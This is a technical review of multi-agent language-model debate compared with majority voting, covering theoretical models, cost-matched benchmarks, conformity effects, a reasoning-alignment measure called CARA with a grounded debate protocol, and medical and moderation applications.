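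Debate also beat the vote on some tasks. Qwen's best debate setting scored 85.7% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 83.0% for the vote, and it had smaller leads on the other common-sense set and on judging chatbot replies. On professional medicine, all nine of Qwen's debate settings beat the vote, and the best got 222 of 272 questions right instead of 216. But Llama's vote beat all nine of its debate settings on the same questions, so Qwen's six-question lead is weak evidence that debate helps with medicine. When Choi and colleagues gave the Qwen agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, the best debate again beat the vote on the medical questions, 229 to 224.

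Whether debate or voting appears more accurate can depend on how answers are extracted from the agents' responses. With the extraction script from Du and colleagues' work, debate scored 75% on grade-school word problems and voting scored 67%. When Choi and colleagues told every agent to put its final answer in a fixed format, which made answers easier to find, debate scored 89% and voting scored 94%. Some of the early enthusiasm for debate may therefore have come from scripts that missed correct answers.

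### Why the exchange might not help

Choi and colleagues explain the results with a simple model in which an agent keeps a count for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total count. When the agent reads a peer's reply, it adds one to the count for the peer's answer.

Suppose an agent's counts are 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so it answers correctly with probability 3/5, or 0.6. It then reads one reply. If the reply is right, the counts become 4 to 2 and the probability rises to 0.667. If the reply is wrong, they become 3 to 3 and the probability falls to 0.5. A peer with the same counts is right with probability 0.6, so the expected new probability is

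0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6

The agent is more likely to move up than down, but a move down is larger, and the two cancel exactly.

The same thing happens with any number of replies. Let *S* be the total of the agent's counts and *p* its probability of answering correctly, so that the count for the right answer is *pS*. If it reads *n* replies that are each right with probability *p*, it adds *np* to that count on average. The expected new probability is

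(*pS* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's chance of being right is a martingale in this model as long as the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself, matches its own. Identical agents that all read the same replies meet this condition. If each agent reads only its neighbours' replies, their beliefs can diverge and the condition can fail.

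The theorem's bigger assumption is that agents count replies without weighing the reasons in them, so a careful proof influences an agent exactly as much as a guess does. Debate is supposed to work through reasons, and the theorem describes what happens if those reasons have no effect. Experiments have to determine whether real agents behave this way.

The experiments only partly support the model. Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds and describe it as essentially flat. Qwen's accuracy stayed at 80% on medicine but fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. The reported figures also seem to start after the first exchange, since they begin at 54% on arithmetic, while Qwen's separate single answers averaged 81%. If so, the largest change was a drop in accuracy before the first reported figure, which the theorem doesn't predict.

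### How agents can agree more without being right more often

Agreement rises in this model even though expected accuracy doesn't. Two agents with counts of 3 to 2 give the same answer with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Suppose both read the same reply. If it is right, both have counts of 4 to 2 and match with probability 0.556. If it is wrong, both have 3 to 3 and match with probability 0.5. The expected chance of a match is now

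0.6 × 0.556 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.533

Each agent still has an expected accuracy of 0.6. Further replies keep raising the expected match rate, because they push the agents' shared belief away from 0.6 in one direction or the other, and agents agree more often when that belief strongly favors one answer.

In a more extreme example, debate can make agents less accurate than a vote without debate. According to the jury theorem, if five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68.3% of the time. If they all adopt the answer of one randomly chosen agent, they agree completely, but their answers are no longer independent, so their vote is right only as often as a single agent, 60% of the time.

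If the agents all adopt the majority's answer instead, each becomes right 68.3% of the time and the accuracy of the vote doesn't change. A researcher who compared this debate with a single agent would find a gain of about eight points, but a vote without any discussion would have produced the same gain. Real agents probably do some of each, which would explain why debate so often beats a single agent but not a vote.

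Choi and colleagues tried to stop agents from abandoning good answers. When agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, Qwen's average in two-round debates rose from 73% to 76%, still just below the plain vote. They also used the answer key to lock in every correct answer as soon as an agent gave it. In one five-round setting, this raised accuracy on formal logic from 44% to 65%. This method only works when the answer is already known, but it shows how many correct answers come up in a debate without becoming the final answer.

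### What could pull a debate towards the truth

Hu and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2025 by taking the content of replies into account. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) set out the argument in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*. Each agent has an underlying reading of the problem and treats every reply as evidence about which reading is correct. A reply counts for more if it would be unlikely under a mistaken reading.

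Suppose two agents make the same error, and each of their replies is three times as likely under a mistaken reading as under the correct one. A third agent gives a derivation that is 20 times as likely under the correct reading. An agent that started with no preference would then favor the correct reading by 20 to 3 × 3, or 20 to 9, even though a vote among the three would choose the wrong answer two to one.

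Hu and colleagues prove that debate can beat a vote if at least one first reply fits the correct reading better than any other and replies are independent once the reading is fixed. Yoa and colleagues point out that this is compatible with the martingale theorem, which covers agents with no such advantage. The two accounts differ on how well a model recognises a good argument. The independence condition is hard to meet because models often share misconceptions.

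Yoa and colleagues propose using debate only for questions where it might help. A lead agent answers alone and consults another only if the probabilities of the words in its answer suggest that it is unsure. This method works only if those probabilities track correctness, and the probability of the final letter did not do so in Bahuguna's tests.

#### Confidence and more varied first answers

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, had agents state their confidence from 0 to 10 along with each answer. If confidence is higher on average for right answers, and agents give confident replies more weight, the expected chance of a right answer rises with each round. In the earlier example, let a right reply add 3 to the agent's count and a wrong one add 1. The expected probability becomes

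0.6 × 6/8 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.65

If wrong replies are more confident, and add 3 while right ones add 1, it falls to 0.55. Models are often overconfident when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to state confidence more accurately and to use that confidence when revising.

They also tried to start the debate with more varied answers by drawing ten and picking five with as many different final answers as possible. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the chance that at least one of the five was right from 79% to 91%. But the selection discards information about how often the model gave each answer. If six of the ten agreed and the other four all differed, the common answer would enter the debate with no more support than each of the others.

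Together, the two changes beat a vote on all eight of Zhu and colleagues' test sets for both models. For Qwen, accuracy rose from 33.5% with a vote to 36.1% on GPQA, and from 80.6% to 82.5% on professional medicine. Varying the first answers alone, which needed no training, beat the vote in 11 of 16 comparisons but lost on the full MMLU benchmark for both models.

The comparison gives the new methods an advantage, because they start with ten answers and then debate for several rounds, while the vote appears to use only five. Zhu and colleagues also report only one vote for each model, so it isn't clear how a vote among the trained agents would have done. The training may account for some of the gain.

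#### Training agents to judge arguments

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add the agent's own criticism to the counting model. After reading its peers, the agent adds some counts based on its own check of their reasoning. Suppose the agent with counts of 3 to 2 reads one reply that is right with probability 0.6, and then adds one count from a check that favors the right answer with probability 0.8. Its expected probability rises from 0.6 to

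(3 + 0.6 + 0.8) / 7 = 0.629

If the check were no better than the agent's existing belief, the probability would stay at 0.6.

The gains shrink with each round for two reasons. An agent's total count keeps growing, so each new check moves it less. The agents' answers also become more alike, which weakens the final vote. If the correlation between the answers of *N* agents is ρ, the vote is worth roughly as much as one among

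*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.5, five agents count for only about 1.7.

Liu and colleagues trained a model to do this kind of checking by showing it two of its own solutions to a mathematics problem and rewarding it for ending with the right answer. In the better version of the training, one solution had the model's most common answer and the other had its second most common. They then ran five agents for one round of debate on four sets of competition problems. Qwen3-8B with ordinary training scored 54.2% with a vote and 53.6% after debate. With the new training, it scored 56.7% with a vote and 61.6% after debate.

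That is the clearest gain from debate in this group of studies, but the debate took ten calls and the vote only five. The same trained model averaged 65.0% with votes over 32 samples on three of the sets and four on the other. A ten-sample vote would probably score between 56.7% and 65.0%, so it might have matched the debate. Training clearly made the model better at using other solutions, but it remains open whether debate is the best use of ten calls.

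### Comparisons at equal cost

Even an equal number of calls isn't an equal cost, because each agent has to read its peers' replies as well as the question. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives the number of independent samples that would use as many tokens as a debate. For *K* agents and *T* rounds, with each agent reading only the previous round, it is

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

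Here *r* is the reply's share of the tokens in a single sample. If the question takes 200 tokens and the reply 800, *r* is 0.8. A debate with three agents and three rounds then uses as many tokens as 18.6 single samples. Most commercial services charge less for the tokens a model reads than for those it writes, so the difference in price would be smaller than the difference in tokens.

In September 2026, Ferreira and colleagues ran the largest test of debate against voting with an equal number of model calls. They compared three agents debating for three rounds with a vote over nine independent samples, using 23 open models with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters and 100 questions per task.

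| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote over nine samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| Grade-school word problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Debate clearly beat a single agent on every task except arithmetic, where there was little room to improve. It didn't beat the vote by a reliable margin on any task, and it scored lower on CommonsenseQA. The two methods generated about the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total when input tokens were included. A comparison at equal total tokens would have given the vote more samples.

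Debate turned wrong answers into right ones in 7.6% of cases and right answers into wrong ones in 4.0%. This is better than the martingale theorem predicts, although agents that simply moved towards the majority would also improve on average. In teams of different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after one, and later rounds added nothing. But across 80 three-model teams, debate scored about one point below a vote among nine independent samples from the same models. As in Liu's study of four models, mixing models helped without any discussion.

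Ferreira and colleagues also found an error that had made debate look worse than it was. A debate transcript grows every round, and for some reasoning models it filled the space available for text. The agents then returned empty answers, which the scoring script marked wrong. In one set of comparisons, debate trailed sampling by 1.8 points before they reran the affected debates with more space, and by 0.1 points afterward. Earlier studies in which transcripts overflowed may have underrated debate for the same reason.

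Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected results from nine published studies of debate and other multi-agent systems. The systems beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those advantages disappeared against a vote or other sampled baseline. Most of the 53 were small enough to be noise. In eight of the studies, the systems averaged worse than baselines that used repeated samples or matched some resource, such as thinking tokens. In the ninth, by Wunderlich and colleagues, the multi-agent systems did better by two points, but on only two comparisons at roughly similar cost. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the collection can't show how often debate helps in general.

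Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a rule for when an exchange should help. Suppose each round turns 20% of wrong agents right and 10% of right agents wrong. If half the agents are right at the start, 10% of all agents improve and 5% get worse, so accuracy rises by five points. If 80% are right at the start, only 4% improve while 8% get worse, and accuracy falls by four points. Accuracy rises only if it starts below

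(rate of correction) / (rate of correction + rate of spoiling)

which is two thirds in this example. The rule assumes that the rates don't depend on how many peers are right, which is unrealistic, but it fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that debate tended to help more on harder test sets.

Debate should help more when agents know different things. If they all read the same question, their messages contain no new evidence, and debate only adds computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split each puzzle's clues among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Debate solved 18% of the puzzles, compared with 8% for a vote among agents that each saw only some of the clues. But the agents failed to combine what they knew, since guessing among the four options would have solved 25% and a single agent with all the clues solved 93%.

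Ferreira and colleagues and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran their own tests only on open models. Ferreira and colleagues chose small ones partly because the strongest models have little room to improve on standard benchmarks. Choi and colleagues tested three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks, and debate and the vote were within two points of each other, but GPT-4 dates from 2023. These results don't rule out a benefit for frontier models on problems they still get wrong.

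### Pressure to agree

Debate can make a unanimous answer less trustworthy. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave 250 MMLU-Pro questions to five copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The copies were unanimous and wrong on 2.4% of questions when they answered independently, and on 16.4% after three rounds of debate. A user who trusted unanimous answers would therefore have been misled about seven times as often after debate. Accuracy was 56.7% after debate and 58.1% for a vote using similar compute, a difference well within the margin of error.

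The split-clue puzzle gives some evidence that agents were following each other. Most of them started with the same tempting wrong answer. An agent abandoned that answer 4% of the time when its four peers also gave it, and 63% of the time when Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced the peers' messages with messages from other puzzles. The irrelevant messages may have confused the agents, so conformity may not explain the whole difference.

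Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested conformity by changing what the agents were told about each other while keeping the procedure the same. Three different models debated under instructions that described how they regarded one another, how much they trusted one another or how they responded to one another's opinions, with descriptions ranging from fully negative to fully positive.

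Of the three kinds of positive instruction, those about responding to others' opinions produced the least reliable consensus. These are the results of such instructions for a team of three open models on MMLU-Pro, counting only questions on which the agents disagreed at first:

| Outcome | Negative instructions | Positive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and correct | 22.6% | 44.9% |
| Unanimous and wrong | 11.2% | 32.0% |
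| Still divided | 66.2% | 23.1% |
| Share of unanimous answers that were correct | 66.9% | 58.4% |

Positive instructions more than doubled the rate of consensus. Correct consensus became twice as common and wrong consensus nearly three times as common, so a unanimous answer was less likely to be right.

For the open models, positive instructions gave more accurate final votes than negative ones in all six comparisons. Agents told to resist each other's opinions can ignore good arguments as well as bad ones. But Shen and colleagues also ran debates with no description of the relationships. Across both teams, debates with fully positive instructions were less accurate than these in 10 of 12 comparisons and more accurate in only one. Even describing the relationships as neutral lowered accuracy in all 12. For a team of GPT models, moving from negative to positive instructions raised consensus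 in only one of six comparisons.

Agents can also express agreement without changing their answers. Qian had committees of two or three models, including several versions of GPT-5.6, discuss 50 opinion questions. When told to seek common ground, agents said they strongly agreed with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the committee. When told to challenge each other, they said this in 10% to 19% of replies. Yet across all the debates, an agent's final choice matched its first more than 90% of the time. Researchers who measure consensus should therefore count the answers agents choose rather than rely on how much they say they agree. Opinion questions have no answer key, so Qian's results can't show whether the agents were right to keep their answers.

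## Whether agents that agree on an answer agree on the reasons

Agents can agree on a correct answer for incompatible reasons. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) illustrates this with an invented example in which three agents agree that atropine is the first drug to give a patient whose slow heartbeat is causing symptoms. One says that atropine stimulates the heart's beta-1 receptors, which respond to adrenaline. Another says that it blocks muscarinic receptors, through which the chemical acetylcholine slows the heart. The third says that it stops the enzyme acetylcholinesterase from breaking acetylcholine down.

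Only the agent that mentioned muscarinic receptors gave the right reason. The medical reference StatPearls (2023) lists atropine as the first-line treatment and describes it as a drug that blocks those receptors. The agent that mentioned the enzyme has the mechanism backwards, because extra acetylcholine would slow the heart further. That error could matter when a patient has been poisoned by a pesticide. Some pesticides inhibit acetylcholinesterase, and *Toxic Bradycardias in the Critically Ill Poisoned Patient* gives atropine as the main treatment for the slow heartbeat that results. A doctor who believed the agent's explanation would expect atropine to make such a patient worse.

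These three agents would be unanimous in a vote. Wang and Yang built a measure called Cross-Agent Reasoning Alignment (CARA) to test whether debate makes such agents reason more alike, and applied it to debates about medical questions.

### How CARA compares two lines of reasoning

CARA keeps only the agents that gave the majority answer, and it needs at least two of them. A script removes each agent's final answer and splits the rest of the text into steps. The steps are the agent's numbered points or bullets if it wrote any, and its sentences otherwise. The script drops steps shorter than 20 characters.

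The software then scores every step from one agent against every step from the other. An entailment classifier estimates the probability that the two steps contradict each other. If the probability is above 0.7, the score is −1. Otherwise, the score is the cosine similarity of the steps' embeddings. The classifier is meant to catch negations, which embeddings handle badly.

Agents write different numbers of steps in different orders, so CARA gives each step the score of its best match in the other agent's text. If *s*(*k*, *l*) is the score for step *k* of agent A and step *l* of agent B, the best match for step *k* scores

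max over *l* of *s*(*k*, *l*)

CARA averages these scores over A's steps and over B's steps, then takes the mean of the two averages. If three agents agree, it averages the results for the three pairs. This gives a number *x* between −1 and 1, which CARA converts to (*x* + 1)/2 so that it runs from 0 to 1. Wang and Yang call the result the hybrid score. They also report the average similarity without the classifier, and a contradiction rate, which is the share of steps whose best match is a contradiction.

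Suppose two agents each write two steps:

- A1: Atropine is the first choice for a slow heartbeat with symptoms.
- A2: It reduces the effect of acetylcholine on the heart.
- B1: For a slow heartbeat with symptoms, doctors give atropine first.
- B2: It increases the effect of acetylcholine on the heart.

With invented but plausible scores, the comparison looks like this:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
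| A1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| A2 | 0.7 | −1 |

A1 matches B1 with a score of 0.9. A2 contradicts B2, but CARA takes the highest score in the row, so it matches A2 with B1 at 0.7. The same happens when it matches B to A. Both averages are 0.8. The hybrid score is 0.9 and the contradiction rate is 0, even though the agents hold opposite views of how atropine works.

Under the formula as written, a step counts as a contradiction only if it contradicts every step the other agent wrote. Contradictions would therefore be harder to find in longer traces, because each step is more likely to be compatible with at least one of the other agent's steps.

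The software could avoid this by finding the most similar step before checking for a contradiction. A2 and B2 differ by one word, so the embedding model would probably pair them, and the classifier would then detect the contradiction. The averages would be (0.9 − 1)/2 = −0.05, giving a hybrid score of 0.475 and a contradiction rate of 0.5.

Wang and Yang's appendix on implementation lists the classifier, the embedding model and the threshold, but it doesn't make clear which order the software uses. Their results suggest that the hybrid score and the contradiction rate treat contradictions differently. When agents answered independently on one question set, the contradiction rate was 0.108 and the average similarity was 0.801. Scoring each of those contradictions as −1 instead of about 0.8 would have lowered the average by about 0.19, but it fell by only 0.011. The hybrid score therefore seems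 to miss nearly all the contradictions that the contradiction rate counts, and so to measure little more than similarity.

### What changed after the agents debated

Wang and Yang tested three copies of Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 72B. They used 500 four-option questions from MedQA and 499 questions from MedThink-Bench, which covers ten areas of medicine and averages about 7.5 options per question. Experts had listed the reasoning steps that lead to the answer for each MedThink-Bench question.

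The standard debate had one exchange after the independent answers. In a control condition, three agents voted without debating. The results below cover only agents that shared the majority answer:

| | MedQA similarity | MedQA contradiction rate | MedThink-Bench similarity | MedThink-Bench contradiction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent vote | 0.801 | 0.108 | 0.801 | 0.161 |
| Before debate | 0.801 | 0.104 | 0.801 | 0.144 |
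| After debate | 0.787 | 0.035 | 0.769 | 0.054 |

After debate, the agents contradicted each other less, but their reasoning also became less similar. Wang and Yang call this the "consistency illusion", because someone who noticed only the drop in contradictions might conclude that the agents had come to agree on their reasons.

Debate and the independent vote were about equally accurate, at 84.2% and 83.8% on MedQA and 41.5% each on MedThink-Bench. This fits Choi and colleagues' martingale result, in which discussion changes individual answers without making them more accurate on average.

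After debate, the agents also left out more of what the experts considered relevant. Between them, they mentioned 80.2% of the experts' steps, compared with 88.8% when they answered independently.

Wang and Yang suggest that agents delete disputed statements without replacing them with shared ones, or adopt another agent's answer without its reasons. They didn't test either explanation. The agents may simply have written less the second time because of how the prompts were worded. The first prompt included an instruction to think step by step. In the second, agents were instructed to use the other replies as additional information and give an answer in a fixed format, although a general instruction to reason step by step was still in place. Shorter replies would contain fewer claims to contradict, fewer steps to match and fewer of the experts' points. In one set of 100 MedThink-Bench questions,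 5% of the agents that shared the majority answer gave no reasoning steps after debate.

### How strong the evidence is

Debate had a negligible overall effect on hybrid scores on MedQA, which averaged 0.892 after debate and 0.895 with the independent vote. Wang and Yang report this difference as a Cohen's *d* of −0.08, with a margin of error that included zero. Cohen's *d* divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

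The effect was larger on MedThink-Bench, at −0.30. Wang and Yang think the benchmark's additional options allow the reasoning to diverge more. They repeated the test on 100 of its questions with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and found a much larger effect of −1.32. The direction was the same for both models, but the size of the effect for Llama is uncertain because the sample was only 100 questions.

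#### Missing questions

After debate, CARA scores were missing for 76 MedQA questions (15.2%) and 71 MedThink-Bench questions (14.2%), up from 2 and 28 before debate. Wang and Yang say these questions had no majority answer, and they conclude that debate created disagreement.

The reported accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with this. An accuracy of 84.2% on MedQA means 421 correct answers, but only 424 questions supposedly had a majority. If the other 76 counted as wrong, the majority was right 99% of the time. More likely, some of the 76 had a usable answer but lacked reasoning that CARA could score. On MedThink-Bench, 35 debates dropped out of the comparison with the experts because an agent had written no readable steps, and these probably account for about half of the 71 missing questions.

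The missing questions were probably harder than average, which makes the remaining agents look more consistent than they were. Wang and Yang therefore recalculated the contradiction rate after debate, assuming that every step in the missing debates was a contradiction. The rate rose from 0.035 to 0.182 on MedQA and from 0.054 to 0.188 on MedThink-Bench. Under this extreme assumption, agents contradicted each other more after debate than when they answered independently. When Wang and Yang instead filled the gaps with the independent agents' average rates, the rates after debate were 0.046 and 0.069, still lower than for independent answers.

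Wang and Yang did the same for the hybrid score, filling the gaps with 0.5, and report that debate still scored below the independent vote. This doesn't test the finding, because adding low scores could only lower debate's already low average. A more demanding test would fill the gaps with high scores, and a perfect score of 1 in every gap would put debate slightly above the independent vote on both question sets. Near-perfect alignment on the hardest questions is unlikely, though, so the fall in similarity on MedThink-Bench is better supported than the fall in contradictions.

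#### Checks against human ratings

Three medically trained raters judged 50 pairs of MedThink-Bench traces with the same final answer. Without knowing CARA's scores, they rated how well the reasoning in each pair matched on a scale of 1 to 5. The raters agreed closely with each other, but the rank correlation between their average ratings and the hybrid score was only 0.26, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance with 50 pairs. Plain similarity correlated slightly more strongly with the ratings, at 0.31.

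Wang and Yang point out that all 50 pairs had hybrid scores between 0.76 and 0.98, and that a narrow range makes a strong correlation harder to find. The average rating rose with the score, from 4.00 in the lowest third to 4.65 in the middle and 4.71 in the highest. But the system averages they compare fall in the same range, between 0.88 and 0.95, so a measure that separates pairs poorly there is a weak basis for comparing the systems.

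A high score is also weak evidence that two agents' reasoning is compatible. Wang and Yang scored some pairs of agents that had chosen different final answers, and those pairs got between 0.83 and 0.95. Medical reasoning about the same patient uses much of the same vocabulary whichever answer it supports. GPT-4o, which they used as a second judge, gave these pairs only 2 or 3 out of 5.

The human ratings suggest that cases like the atropine example are uncommon. Even the pairs in the lowest third averaged 4.00, the score raters were told to give pairs with the same core reasoning and key facts.

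For each question set, Wang and Yang also took the 50 correct answers with the lowest hybrid scores after standard debate and sorted them by fixed rules. Only two cases on MedQA and one on MedThink-Bench had contradictory premises. The largest group, with 23 cases on MedQA and 18 on MedThink-Bench, had reasoning that was different but not contradictory. Wang and Yang class this as a severe failure, although different reasons can all be valid. If the hybrid score misses contradictions, the lowest-scoring answers may not include the worst contradictions, so these counts can't show how often contradictory reasoning occurs across all the debates.

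### The Grounded Debate Protocol

Wang and Yang tried to align the agents' reasoning by changing the prompts. Their Grounded Debate Protocol requires each step to have up to three labeled parts:

- a claim, which is one specific medical statement that could be false
- a ground, which is a named fact, mechanism or guideline that supports the claim
- a stance, added in the debate round, which says whether the agent agrees with, disagrees with or extends a particular claim by another agent.

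An agent that disagrees must give its own reason. The prompt also tells agents to change their answers only if they find a factual error in their own reasoning or read a more convincing reason, not simply because others disagree.

Wang and Yang illustrate the difference with a patient whose fasting blood sugar is 140 mg/dL on two occasions. In the standard debate, two agents recommend metformin, refer vaguely to the "clinical picture" and endorse each other's analysis. In the grounded version, one agent cites the American Diabetes Association's threshold of 126 mg/dL on two occasions, and the other cites the association's recommendation of metformin as the first drug. A reader could check both statements. The grounded protocol needs no extra calls to the model and makes the replies about 9% longer.

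Its effect on alignment was large. Compared with standard debate, Cohen's *d* was 1.43 for Qwen on MedQA, 1.62 for Qwen on MedThink-Bench and 1.99 for Llama. The effect on accuracy was, if anything, negative:

| Qwen 2.5 72B | Independent vote | Standard debate | Grounded debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, hybrid score | 0.895 | 0.892 | 0.952 |
| MedQA, accuracy | 83.8% | 84.2% | 81.4% |
| MedThink-Bench, hybrid score | 0.895 | 0.881 | 0.953 |
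| MedThink-Bench, accuracy | 41.5% | 41.5% | 39.1% |

For Llama, accuracy was 49% with the independent vote, 47% after standard debate and 43% after grounded debate. Accuracy was lower after grounded debate than with the independent vote in all three tests, by 2.4 points in both Qwen tests and 6.0 points for Llama. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the Llama difference amounts to six questions. On MedQA, however, the gap between grounded and standard debate came close to significance (*p* = 0.061). The grounded protocol may have no effect on accuracy or may reduce it slightly, but these results give no evidence that it improves accuracy.

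Agents contradicted each other more often after grounded debate than after standard debate. The contradiction rate was 0.098 versus 0.035 on MedQA, and 0.127 versus 0.054 on MedThink-Bench. Wang and Yang argue that disagreements are easier to see when agents make specific claims. "Atropine inhibits acetylcholinesterase" can contradict another agent's step, while "the clinical picture supports atropine" is too vague to contradict much. If they are right, the higher rate is useful to anyone checking the reasoning, and a low contradiction rate is a poor target for designers of debate systems.

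#### Whether the format inflates the score

Agents that all fill in the same form will produce similar text, even if their reasoning is no closer than before. To control for this, Wang and Yang removed the words "claim", "ground" and "stance" where they served as labels. The advantage over standard debate shrank by only 6% to 10%. They also estimated the effect of the format before any debate. This effect was 0.62 on MedQA, compared with 1.51 for the debate that followed.

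These checks rule out the labels as the main cause, but not the rest of the format. To take a stance on a claim, an agent usually has to restate it. An agent that writes "I agree that kidney function is normal" adds a step that closely matches the other agent's text, even if its own answer didn't depend on kidney function. Wang and Yang attribute much of the gain to stances making agents share vocabulary and logical structure. Comparing only the claims and grounds would show how much alignment remains without the stances.

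GPT-4o's ratings provide some independent support. Pairs from grounded debates averaged 4.86 out of 5, and pairs from standard debates averaged 4.50. But GPT-4o rated only 28 pairs of one kind and 22 of the other, and the text showed which format each pair came from.

After grounded debate, the agents mentioned 85.6% of the experts' reasoning steps, more than the 80.2% after standard debate but less than the 88.8% for agents that never talked to each other. The grounded agents had mentioned 88.2% before their debate. Their similarity to each other rose from 0.836 to 0.914 during the debate, while their similarity to the experts barely rose, from 0.807 to 0.813 on the hybrid scale.

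### Alignment without accuracy

CARA compares agents only with each other, not with the facts, so agents that share a mistake can get a high score. In one of Wang and Yang's cases, a man was in shock from heavy bleeding, and two of the three grounded agents first stated that the resistance of the blood vessels falls in this condition. It rises, because the vessels tighten to keep up blood pressure. Both agents corrected themselves and chose the right treatment. If both had kept the false statement, CARA would have counted their matching steps as alignment.

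Wang and Yang write, "High CARA scores indicate that agents reason consistently, not that they reason correctly." They recommend using the measure alongside accuracy for diagnosis, and don't present the protocol as a way to get more correct answers.

They also don't report whether questions with higher alignment had more correct answers. A user deciding whether to trust an answer would need that comparison most, and averages for whole systems can't replace it. For example, grounded debate could have raised alignment by about the same amount on every question, leaving the ranking of trustworthy and untrustworthy answers unchanged. Parulekar and colleagues found that correct traces shared only slightly more steps than wrong ones, which gives little reason to expect a strong relationship between alignment and correctness.

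Alignment could still be useful to someone who needs the reasons as well as the answer, such as a doctor trying to predict a drug's side effects.

### When different reasons accompany an easy case

In content moderation, Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, treat it as a good sign when agents agree for different reasons. They used 600 online comments from a dataset that records each human rater's judgment of how hateful a comment is. Five agents, all running on the same model, decided whether to keep or remove each comment and explained why. Each had instructions to judge from a different perspective: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law.

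Wawer and Chudziak sorted the comments by whether the agents largely agreed and whether the embeddings of their explanations were similar. They then looked at how much the human raters had disagreed about the comments in each group, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Agents' verdicts | Agents' explanations | Comments | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | 118 | 0.351 |
| Same | Similar | 24 | 0.638 |
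| Different | Different | 382 | 0.751 |
| Different | Similar | 76 | 0.782 |

People disagreed least about the 118 comments on which the agents reached the same verdict for different reasons. Wawer and Chudziak take this as a sign that several independent reasons support the verdict. They propose accepting such verdicts automatically while keeping the different explanations. They would have a person review comments on which the agents reasoned alike but reached different verdicts, because the agents may weigh the same considerations differently.

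Wawer and Chudziak's *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) found the same ordering in a larger test. Agents gave the same verdict for different reasons on 197 of 1,000 comments, and human disagreement about those comments was again the lowest, at 0.34. The full four-way sorting identified the comments that people disagreed about most, with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the agreement rate among ten samples from a single agent. The explanations therefore seem to contain some information that repeated verdicts lack. Wawer and Chudziak are more cautious about agreement for different reasons in this later paper. They note that it doesn't by itself show that a verdict would hold up with other models or policies.

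Obvious cases could produce the same pattern. If a comment threatens violence against a religious group, one agent can cite the harm, another the site's rules and another the law. Their reasons differ because they had instructions to look for different things, and people agree about the comment because it is plainly unacceptable. When all five agents had the same instructions, sorting the comments into four groups no longer did better than measuring the similarity of the explanations alone. The raters could also share a bias, so low disagreement among them doesn't show that a verdict is correct.

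The moderation results are compatible with Wang and Yang's concern because a comment can break several rules at once, whereas at most one of the three explanations of atropine can be correct.

*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) instead treats different reasons as a sign of error in medical answers. It proposes a check for questions on which eight samples all give the same answer. A script extracts the concluding claim from each explanation, and a classifier tests whether the claims imply one another. The premise is that explanations based on real knowledge will give the same mechanism, while explanations for a shared error will differ because no true mechanism supports the answer and each justification is made up. The check should catch some wrong answers, but not those that come from a common misconception, because every explanation could then give the same false mechanism.

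*Unanimously Wrong* adds a second check that could catch some of these cases. The check searches for evidence against the unanimous answer, shows it to the model and counts how many of the eight samples keep their answer. For example, a medical source can contradict a misconception that all eight samples share.

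## Consensus in medical and legal question answering

Developers often model medical AI systems on a hospital team meeting. Several agents take the roles of specialists, discuss a patient and settle on one answer. Developers hope that discussion will produce more correct answers, and that a doctor can trust an agreed answer more than one model's opinion. Tests provide some evidence that discussion improves accuracy, but very little that agreement makes an answer more trustworthy.

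### A panel that orders its own tests

Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, in which one language model plays five doctors, has produced some of the most impressive results. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025.

Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The system then asks questions or orders tests, and a second model with access to the full case file reveals a finding only when the system asks for it. A third model compares the system's diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if both would lead to largely the same treatment.

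One of the five doctors ranks the likely diagnoses, and another picks tests to tell them apart. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
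| Panel using o3, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| Panel using o3, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

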